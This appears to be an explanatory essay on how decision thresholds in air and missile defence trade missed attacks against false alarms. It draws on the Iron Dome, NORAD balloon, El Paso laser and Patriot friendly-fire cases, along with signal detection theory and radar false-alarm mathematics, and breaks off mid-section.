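# Decision thresholds in fast-response military AI: how small anomalies and sensor faults can lead to the use of force

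## What a decision threshold is and where it sits between sensor and weapon

A decision threshold is the score that an object or event must reach before a system raises an alarm, classifies an object as hostile or fires a weapon. The system computes the score from sensor data to measure how much the object or event looks like a threat. Engineers may base it on speed, flight path, the strength of a radar echo or the output of a trained program. With *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold, the rule is to act when *s* ≥ *t*. Air and missile defences use thresholds because there may be only seconds between the first sign of an object and the last chance to stop it, and no operator can study raw radar returns in that time. Somebody has to choose *t* beforehand, and that choice determines how the system responds when a flock of birds, a balloon or a burst of gunfire produces a score near *t*.

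The Israeli army had to defend one such choice publicly in March 2018. Its Iron Dome system tracks rockets and shells by radar, calculates where they will land and launches interceptor missiles at those heading for inhabited areas. On Sunday 25 March, batteries in southern Israel launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from a Hamas live-fire exercise in the Gaza Strip, although nobody had fired a rocket. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reported about 20 interceptors, while Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reported 10. At roughly $50,000 each, they cost between half a million and a million dollars. Sirens sent thousands of residents into shelters shortly before midnight.

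Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, told reporters the next day that there had been neither a human nor a technical error. The radar had picked up something that left the ground on a path towards the village of Zikim and behaved like a ballistic projectile. "There was system over-sensitivity, and we had five seconds to decide," he said. According to Ahronheim, the air force had raised the sensitivity because it expected demonstrations in Gaza in the following weeks. Raising sensitivity means lowering *t*, so weaker evidence is enough.

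Haimovich stood by the setting. "We want to maximize defense, and that carries a price," he said in Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. He had not cared at the time whether the projectile was a mortar round, a rocket or a heavy machine-gun bullet. He also said that in quiet periods he would intercept things he would let pass in an emergency, and that he was not worried about running out of interceptors. By the general's reasoning, a needless launch wastes little but money, so a low threshold seems to do little harm. But Gross pointed out that residents who run to shelters for nothing may take the next siren less seriously. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) described an earlier case, in which a battery near Ashkelon fired at gunfire in Gaza after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive. That interceptor blew up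 in mid-air because it had no target.

About two hours after the 2018 launches, an Israeli tank shelled two Hamas observation posts in northern Gaza. By then the army had announced that there had been no rockets. It justified the shelling by the gunfire itself, saying it took any fire towards Israel seriously. Gross took this as a sign that the army may have wrongly believed that Hamas had aimed its exercise at Israel. People ordered the tank fire, and they had far more than five seconds to think. It is unclear from the published accounts whether they would have ordered it over the same gunfire on a night without sirens and interceptors.

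### One object from radar contact to missile

There are usually four steps between sensor and weapon, each with its own threshold: detection, tracking, classification and engagement. Iron Dome completes them in seconds, so a slower case shows them more clearly. On 12 February 2023 a US fighter shot down an unidentified object over Lake Huron, the third such shoot-down in three days. That evening General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD (the joint US-Canadian air-defence command), described the episode to reporters almost hour by hour (Department of Defense transcript, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023).

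Detection comes first. A radar receives echoes from hills, rain, birds and insects as well as aircraft. Its processor keeps only the echoes that are strong enough and, in many radars, come from objects moving fast enough. A detection that passes these filters is called a contact. NORAD had one at 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on 11 February, about 70 miles north of the US border in Canadian airspace.

Tracking software needs more than one contact to establish an object. It links contacts from successive sweeps into a path and drops the path when too few follow; a typical rule might require three contacts in five sweeps. The Lake Huron object repeatedly fell below this kind of threshold. VanHerck sent F-15 fighters, which arrived at 7:04 p.m., close to dark. They had no data link to receive the ground radar's picture, and they found nothing. The ground operators then lost the track as well, and NORAD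 called the event an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck thought it "likely" that this was the same object but had not confirmed it, so whoever linked the two tracks made a judgement on incomplete evidence.

NORAD classified objects by a list of conditions rather than a number. VanHerck could fire without anyone's approval if an object committed a hostile act, such as launching a missile or dropping a bomb, or showed hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into an attacking position. This object did neither, and he judged it no military threat both while it crossed Lake Michigan and after it was destroyed.

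Engagement, the firing of a weapon at a target, therefore needed permission from above him. His superiors considered whether the object endangered air traffic, whether it had passed over sensitive sites such as missile fields, and what the debris might hit. The choice of weapon also involved thresholds. The crews set aside a radar-guided missile because radar could barely track such a small object, and the gun because they would have had to fly dangerously close. The heat-seeking AIM-9X worked because the object stood out enough against the sky in infrared for the missile's seeker to follow it.

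### Four outcomes and three modes

Any threshold, at any of these steps, can produce four results.

| | Score passes the threshold | Score stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| **A real threat is there** | Hit | Miss |
| **No threat is there** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A hit here means a correct alarm, not a missile striking its target. Filling in the table requires knowledge of what the object was and agreement on what counts as a threat, both of which are often missing in practice. If only rockets count as threats, the Iron Dome launches were a response to a false alarm. Haimovich's remark that he did not care what kind of projectile it was implies a wider definition, which might also include heavy machine-gun rounds heading for a village. The army's statement that it had identified no rocket launches supports the narrower definition, as does the fact that the interceptor was designed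 to destroy rockets and shells.

The table also applies separately to each step. The detection of the Lake Huron object was correct, since fighters found something there. On VanHerck's assessment, the object counted as a correct rejection under NORAD's test for hostility. Fighters still shot it down with a missile because the governments had a second route to engagement that did not require the object to meet that test.

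The consequences of a false alarm depend on who or what stands between the threshold and the weapon. Under human approval, a score above the threshold sends a proposal to a person, and the weapon fires only if that person consents. In veto mode, the system fires unless a person stops it in time. In fully automatic operation, the system fires without any human step once the score passes the threshold. Military writers often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, respectively.

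Human approval and veto mode may look alike on a console, with the same display, operator and countdown, but they lead to opposite results when the operator is confused, busy or too slow to respond. Human approval then ends without a launch, even if the threat is real, while veto mode ends with a launch, even if the threat is false. Either error would be disastrous. A threshold that is tolerable for alerting an operator can therefore be reckless if the same score triggers a launch.

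Iron Dome seems to have required human approval to intercept in 2018. Haimovich praised the battery commander for making the proper decision to intercept, which implies that the commander had a choice. None of the newspaper accounts describes what the commander saw or had to press. If the display presented the gunfire as a projectile bound for Zikim, five seconds gave the commander little chance to reach a different judgment, and the low threshold had in effect largely determined the decision already. Such time pressure cannot explain the Lake Huron case, where almost a day passed between the first contact and the missile.

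### A filter is also a threshold

A few weeks earlier, the object over Lake Huron might never have appeared on a radar screen. A radar can measure how fast something moves towards or away from it, because that motion shifts the frequency of the echo. Most slow echoes come from things of no military interest, so operators set what VanHerck called velocity gates, which discard echoes outside a chosen range of speeds. The measured speed is the score, and the lower edge of the gate is the threshold. VanHerck told reporters that if operators opened the gate down to zero, "you would see a lot more information".

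A Chinese surveillance balloon showed the drawback of filtering out slow objects. It crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States at roughly the speed of the wind before a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. NORAD then reset its radar filters to keep slower objects and those with weaker echoes. NORAD's deputy commander told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that with a lower filter the radar also picks up birds and possibly dust in the wind.

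Misses at a filter are harder to notice than false alarms, because nobody sees the echoes that the processor discards. VanHerck said that analysts had found earlier high-altitude balloons only by reconstructing their flights afterwards. Reporters asked why NORAD had not changed the gates the previous August, when officials had briefed Congress on the Chinese balloon programme. He answered that nobody had seen a need until the balloon of early 2023 drew attention to how slowly such objects move.

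Lowering an early threshold also gives every later one more to screen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a speed filter passes 100 harmless echoes a day, that one in ten of them lasts long enough to form a track, and that one track in ten looks strange enough for a commander to send up fighters. That makes one needless flight a day. If the filter is widened to pass 1,000 harmless echoes and the later ratios stay the same, there are ten needless flights a day. The real ratios could differ, since the newly admitted echoes may be easier or harder to dismiss than the old ones. Still, later steps can hold down the number of needless flights only if they become stricter, which was probably less likely in February 2023, when NORAD was on heightened alert.

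From 10 to 12 February, US fighters shot down three objects. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first was at around 40,000 feet off northeastern Alaska on the 10th, the second at a similar height over Canada's Yukon on the 11th, and the third at about 20,000 feet over Lake Huron on the 12th. The filter change can explain why the objects appeared on NORAD's screens, but not why they were shot down, and officials were cautious even about its effect on detection. Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defence who briefed alongside VanHerck, said that it "may at least partly explain" the increase in detections, and the deputy commander said that it "probably" enabled the later ones.

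The effect of the heightened alert is harder to separate from that of the filter, because both changed in the same days and VanHerck cited them together. DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar 'gates' to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023) quotes John Kirby, a White House spokesman, as saying "we think we're seeing more is because we're looking for more", which covers both new radar settings and people watching more closely. At the briefing, neither Dalton nor VanHerck gave a count of contacts before and after the change, the minimum needed to estimate how much each contributed. NORAD had also been sending fighters after doubtful tracks for years, and the tracks had sometimes turned out to be birds or weather, or had never been identified.

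The decision to fire had a different cause. As far as VanHerck could recall, NORAD and its US sister command had never before that month fired on an airborne object over American territory. His own authority to fire did not apply, since he saw neither a hostile act nor hostile intent. President Biden ordered the shoot-downs, together with Prime Minister Trudeau in the Yukon case, on the grounds that the objects flew at airliner altitudes and might be gathering intelligence. Dalton called this acting "out of an abundance of caution" and conceded that companies and research organisations fly harmless objects at the same altitudes. If the two governments had kept to the test of hostile act or intent, the same gates would have produced the same tracks, but no missiles would have been fired. In effect, the governments lowered the threshold for engagement for a few days, without setting it down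 as a number.

### The laser near El Paso

A more recent case also involves balloons, though the evidence is weaker. On the night of 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, but reopened it within hours. The Trump administration blamed a Mexican drug cartel's drone. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) includes a different account from an unnamed US official, who said that Customs and Border Protection had used a military laser earlier that week to shoot down a supposed cartel drone that now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. Multiple sources told CBS News that the laser had brought down at least one such balloon. Sources in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace closure*, by Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues,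 also mentioned balloons and said that border agents, not soldiers, had controlled the weapon.

Several major outlets support the balloon story, all citing unnamed sources, but no agency seems to have confirmed it on the record. At a Senate hearing on 26 February, Pentagon official Mark Ditlevson defended the use of the laser ("This was not a failure"), while Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026) still attributed the balloon to press reports. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) contradicts the story, reporting that the first firing hit nothing. By August the trade press treated the balloon version as settled, and DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year* (2026) stated without qualification that officials had been dealing with mylar balloons.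 Agents probably did fire on a balloon. The evidence linking that firing to the closure is weaker, since ABC News (2026) could not establish whether it or a second incident had prompted the closure.

The second mistake, about two weeks later, is better attested. Near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles southeast of El Paso, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that, according to members of Congress, belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The agencies involved confirmed in a joint statement that they had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone, but KERA News' *Pentagon mistakenly brings down Border Patrol drone in West Texas, lawmakers say* (2026) noted that they did not identify it as the government's own. Unlike the balloon, this target really was a drone, and a sharper camera or a stricter threshold for "drone" would only have confirmed that. The soldiers did not know whose drone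 it was because the border agency had not told them about its flight. A threshold can sort objects only by the evidence that goes into the score, which here did not include the border agency's flight plan.

### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

A score can come from fixed rules or from a learned classifier. Engineers write fixed rules themselves, for example to discard echoes slower than a set speed, or to propose an interception if the calculated landing point lies inside a town. When such a rule lets gunfire through, an engineer can in principle find the condition responsible and change it. A learned classifier is trained by a procedure that adjusts many internal parameters until the program sorts labelled examples well. It then typically gives each new object a number between 0 and 1, which users may take for a probability, often with less justification than they suppose. People still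 choose the threshold for that number, but there are no written conditions that explain why a particular balloon scored 0.9.

NORAD's velocity gates are fixed rules, and people classified the detected objects and gave the orders that followed. Accounts of Iron Dome in 2018 mention no learned classifier, and they describe a calibrated sensitivity and a projectile that behaved ballistically, which fits a fixed rule about trajectories. Patriot, the American air-defence system that shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003, also applied preset criteria to their flight. For El Paso, reporters described what agents and soldiers believed about their targets but gave no details of any software that helped them identify an object. The case therefore shows human misidentification and poor coordination, but the role of automation is unknown. None of these episodes can show how often a learned classifier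 would make the same mistakes.

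## How a threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms

Lowering the threshold for a score means fewer missed attacks and more false alarms, and raising it means the reverse, whether the score comes from a fixed rule or a learned classifier. Signal detection theory, which statisticians, radar engineers and psychologists developed between the 1930s and the 1960s, quantifies this tradeoff. An engineer can use it to calculate the best threshold if somebody can estimate how likely an attack is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

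### The best threshold

The theory goes back to a 1933 paper by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson on choosing between two explanations of the same data, which here are "attack" and "no attack". The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if there is an attack, divided by their probability if there is none. If a missile is fifty times as likely as a harmless aircraft to produce a certain radar track, that track has a likelihood ratio of 50. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given maximum rate of false alarms, an observer detects the most attacks by acting whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox applied the idea to radar in *The Theory of Signal Detectability* (1954), and Green and Swets to human perception in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

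The best cut-off follows from a comparison of expected losses. Let *p* be the base rate, the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the sensor data *x*. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each measured against the correct decision in the same situation. Firing brings an expected loss of *A* times the probability, given *x*, that there is no attack. Holding fire brings an expected loss of *M* times the probability, given *x*, that there is one. By Bayes' rule, those two probabilities stand in the proportion (1 − *p*) × P(*x* | no attack) to *p* × P(*x* | attack). Firing therefore costs less when

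*M* × *p* × P(*x* | attack) > *A* × (1 − *p*) × P(*x* | no attack),

and dividing both sides gives the rule:

P(*x* | attack) / P(*x* | no attack) > (*A* × (1 − *p*)) / (*M* × *p*).

The left side is the likelihood ratio and the right side is its best threshold. Suppose that harmless objects outnumber attacks by 10,000 to 1 and that a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. The right side is then 100, so the system should fire only when an attack would be over 100 times as likely as a harmless object to produce the evidence. General Haimovich's defence of the Iron Dome setting in effect claims that a false alarm does little harm compared with a miss, so *A*/*M* is small. A small *A*/*M* lowers the threshold, while the rarity of attacks raises it, though less so in a crisis, when commanders think an attack more likely.

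Nobody knows *p* for a war that has not begun, and few officers would put a number on the loss of an airliner or a barracks. But a critic can still use the formula in reverse. Any threshold is the best one for some combination of base rate and harm done by each kind of error, so the critic can work out what the people who set it must have assumed if they chose well.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical system, harmless objects have scores centred on 0 and attacks have scores centred on 5. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a score *s* is then e^(5*s* − 12.5). Because this ratio always rises with *s*, setting a threshold on the score is equivalent to setting one on the ratio.

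| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms per million harmless objects | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.3 | about 270,000 |
| 4 | 84% | 32 | about 1,800 |
| 3 | 98% | 1,350 | about 12 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 22,750 | about 0.08 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 cuts missed attacks by a factor of seven, from 16% to a little over 2%, but multiplies false alarms by about 43. With 10,000 harmless objects for every attack, 4 is the best threshold if a miss is about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and 3 is the best if it is about 820 times as bad. Two commanders who agree on how the radar performs could therefore choose different thresholds because they weigh the two errors differently. Lowering the threshold again, to 2, would catch only about two more attacks in a hundred and add more than 21,000 false alarms per million harmless objects.

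The factor of 43 depends on the bell curve, which thins out very quickly far from its centre. Real backgrounds often contain more extreme echoes than a bell curve predicts, in which case raising the threshold reduces false alarms by less than the table suggests. Such extreme scores are rare, so engineers also have the least data on them.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of attacks detected against the share of harmless objects that cause false alarms, for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing passes, and ends at the top right, where everything does. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the right side of the formula. If the score contains no information, the curve is a straight diagonal, while a good score makes it bow towards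 the top left corner. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. To reduce both misses and false alarms, engineers have to separate the scores of attacks and harmless objects more widely, for instance with a sharper radar or a new kind of evidence.

### How radars hold the false-alarm rate constant

A radar processor has no estimate of *p* or of the costs for each patch of sky, so engineers usually follow Neyman and Pearson. They fix a tolerable probability of false alarm and derive the threshold from it. But background noise varies with rain, waves, terrain and jamming, so a fixed threshold doesn't keep the false-alarm rate constant. In the standard model, the probability that noise of average power *m* exceeds a threshold *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*). A threshold of 13.8 times the average gives one false alarm per million tests. If the average noise power doubles and the threshold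 stays the same, the rate rises to one per thousand.

Constant-false-alarm-rate detection avoids this by scaling the threshold to the noise nearby. The processor divides the distance along the beam into short intervals called cells. To test one cell, it averages the power in *N* reference cells around it and multiplies the average by

*N*(*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1),

where *P* is the false-alarm probability that the engineers want. The multiplier comes from the same noise model. If it is *a*, noise in the tested cell exceeds *a* times the reference average with probability (1 + *a*/*N*)^(−*N*), and setting this equal to *P* and solving for *a* gives the formula. For 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the multiplier is about 21.9. With perfect knowledge of the noise it would be 13.8, so having to estimate the noise from only 16 cells raises the threshold by almost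 60%. In return, noise that doubles everywhere also doubles the threshold, and the false-alarm rate does not move.

This works only if the reference cells resemble the tested one. Suppose the tested cell lies just inside a rainstorm whose echoes are ten times as strong as the noise in clear air, and half of the 16 reference cells lie outside the storm. The average is then too low, and the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to about one in 2,800. If all the reference cells lie in clear air, the probability rises to about one in eight. If the tested cell instead lies just outside the storm, strong echoes in half the reference cells raise the threshold to more than five times its proper level, and the radar can miss a small missile.

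A stray pulse from another transmitter may also stand out from the neighbouring cells as sharply as a real echo, and scaling the threshold to the noise does not prevent this. Patriot crews appear to have had this kind of problem in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriots fired at phantom targets, and an Army official acknowledged in 1992 that electronic noise from other American systems was the cause.

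### What share of alarms is real

An operator who sees an alarm needs its predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. Let *H* be the share of attacks that the system detects and *F* the share of harmless objects that cause a false alarm. Real alarms then make up *p* × *H* of all observed objects and false ones (1 − *p*) × *F*, so

predictive value = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When attacks are rare, *p* is tiny, and even a very small *F* can produce more false alarms than real ones. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that in 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system detected 99% of missiles and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of sorties (invented rates, not Patriot's), it would produce about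 9 real alarms and 41 false ones, so only about 18% of alarms would be real. Detecting every missile would still leave that share at about 18%. For 90% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 41,000 sorties.

Besides the nine missiles, Iraq fired six that Patriot crews let pass because of where they would land, according to a US Central Command spokesperson cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Counting all fifteen raises the predictive value in the example to 27%. Whether errors are counted per sortie or per observation matters more. Up to 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If every unit had observed every sortie once, one error per million observations would have led to two or three attacks on friendly aircraft,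 compared with the two aircraft that Patriot batteries actually fired at.

### Patriot in Iraq

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer uses fixed rules to classify each radar track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The system needs human approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it.

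*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of needless firing because a missed missile might have destroyed a city and few friendly objects flew that high. Patriot used the same logic at lower altitudes, where there was much more traffic. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but that changed in 1991, when they needed it to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step by hand.

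In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot's assigned role was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents among Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. In one of the three, an American aircraft fired at a Patriot battery. Patriot fired in the other 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

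About 82% of Patriot's engagements were therefore against real missiles, but its alarms were probably much less reliable. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery and found that ghost missile tracks had appeared on Patriot radars hundreds of times before and during the invasion. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Riggs describes tracks labelled as incoming ballistic missiles that sometimes corresponded to nothing and sometimes to American aircraft. If there were even 200 such tracks and 15 real missiles, only about 7% of missile alarms would have been real. This estimate is rough because it relies on one journalist's count, which includes tracks from before the war. If it is close to correct, crews and procedures stopped almost all the false alarms before launch.

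### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot began to descend, and killed both crew members. The RAF's board of inquiry published its findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

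The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

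The board described the criteria as "very broad". The people who wrote them had drawn on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. Broad criteria work like a low threshold, catching unfamiliar missiles but also causing more false alarms. The board thought the extra false alarms were not worth it and wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board mentions no real anti-radiation missile in its account of the campaign. If Iraq fired none, every alarm of this class was false, however good the radar was.

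The missing reply also seems to have carried too much weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer a challenge and that hostile missiles never answer. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to stay silent. But if there are about 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, the probability that a silent object is a missile is still only about 2%. If 10% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, the probability is about 0.2%. The actual failure rate is not public, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of the system, had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. A flight path like a missile's adds to the evidence, but it adds less when the criteria are broad.

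The board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed without the crew knowing. The equipment had passed a ground check before engine start, but there was no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the flight. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the launch.

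The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which may explain the missing codes. But if the Tornado's equipment had lost all power, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either. Better communications might have helped more, because a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

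The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. The crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system, but had little training in recognising false alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence. But the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Both inquiries found that the crew that fired had followed the rules. That makes the wider British explanation more convincing, because rules that depend on every friendly transponder working will eventually lead a crew to fire at a friendly aircraft.

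Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. In this case the false alarm was the pilot's, based on the Patriot radar's signal. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying within their range.

### The F/A-18 and the ghost tracks

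On 2 April 2003 two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The agreement made both batteries and the command centre more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

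Hawley describes the launch differently. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before any engagement, but left the batteries in automatic mode. When a ballistic missile track appeared, an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. A third version comes from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes it as finding that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

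Central Command and Hawley may be describing the same order, which one reports as a command to fire and the other as a command to get ready. The version in which an operator gave approval is harder to reconcile with an automatic launch. The remedy depends on whether somebody chose to fire. If so, better evidence might have changed the decision. If not, the standby setting was the last safeguard, and the officer removed it without realising.

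Accounts also differ on what the radars detected. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused a false track and there was no missile. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18, which happened to be in the area. The seeker must have had some threshold for accepting a target, and that threshold did not exclude an aircraft.

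In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 war, proposed a mechanism for such tracks. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to reach an object and return. If a pulse from a second, similar radar bounces off the same aircraft and arrives a ten-thousandth of a second after the first radar's echo, the first radar registers a false object, or ghost, 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. The ghost lies further along the same upward line of sight, so it appears higher and faster than the aircraft. In Postol's example, a jet flying at 85% of the speed of sound produces a ghost with the altitude, speed and descent of a short-range Iraqi missile.

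This is Postol's inference, as his title indicates, and he had to estimate where the batteries stood. The inference fits the unusual crowding of radars. John Pike, the director of a defence research group, told MIT Technology Review (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Hawley's statement about interference partly supports the inference, though he does not describe the mechanism. If Postol and Hawley are right, the second battery's report was weak confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both radars.

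Ghost tracks are a poor explanation for the other two incidents, involving the Tornado and the F-16. *Machine Failing* considers them irrelevant to both, and the British inquiry supports this for the Tornado. The radar in that case was tracking a real aircraft, and the broad criteria and the missing reply are enough to explain how the system classified it.

### What the Defense Science Board found

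A Defense Science Board task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" in the short published summary of its classified report. It found that the batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed all nine as successes without reservation. Misses are harder to count. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that an Army history did not fully explain why the system had failed to target several other missiles. If the six that Central Command mentioned were heading for empty ground, the system was right not to engage them.

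The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it named three shortfalls. The first was the failure of Mode 4 identification, and members were puzzled that a problem so familiar from training had not been fixed. The problem was older than they suggested. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said that tests had revealed communication problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. *Machine Failing* reports that operational testing had also shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it.

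The second shortfall was poor data sharing. Radar aircraft, warships and Patriot batteries could not reliably combine their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), written soon after the war, likewise listed training and the links between systems as possible contributors.

The third was a mismatch between Patriot's largely automatic protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks, and the war in Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The invented bell-curve system from the worked example shows how much such a mismatch can matter. A designer who expects as many missiles as aircraft and considers both mistakes equally bad would set the threshold at 2.5, which produces about 255 false alarms over 41,000 harmless sorties. At the ratio seen in Iraq, the best threshold is about 4.2. This reduces the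 expected number of false alarms to less than one, but the system then misses about two of the nine missiles.

Few commanders would accept that, especially when, as in 2003, they feared chemical warheads. If they count a miss as a hundred times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold falls to about 3.3. The system then misses fewer than one missile on average but raises some 22 false alarms, each a possible attack on a friendly aircraft. No setting of this threshold keeps both misses and false alarms low, so the remedy has to include evidence or procedures that better distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft. The task force recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing data more fully and giving operators more control, and suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft.

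During the war, the Air Force greatly raised the threshold for firing Patriot. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

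Brookings, citing the Army's manual, reports that Army crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This distinction takes into account the different consequences of error and the time available for each class of target. However, it applies only after the computer has classified the track, and in 2003 the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

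## Why a faster response allows more false alarms

The Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado by waiting, because sensors measure an object repeatedly and each measurement adds evidence. A system with an earlier deadline gets fewer measurements, so it has to act on weaker evidence. Statisticians have calculated that saving a modest amount of time can multiply false alarms a thousandfold.

### Adding up evidence look by look

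The standard method goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). At each look, the system takes the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio and adds it to a running total, which measures how strongly all the looks together favour an attack. If the total reaches an upper boundary, the system declares an attack. If it falls to a lower boundary, the system dismisses the object. Between the two, it looks again. With α for the tolerable probability of a false alarm and β for the tolerable probability of a miss, Wald's approximate boundaries are

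ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)).

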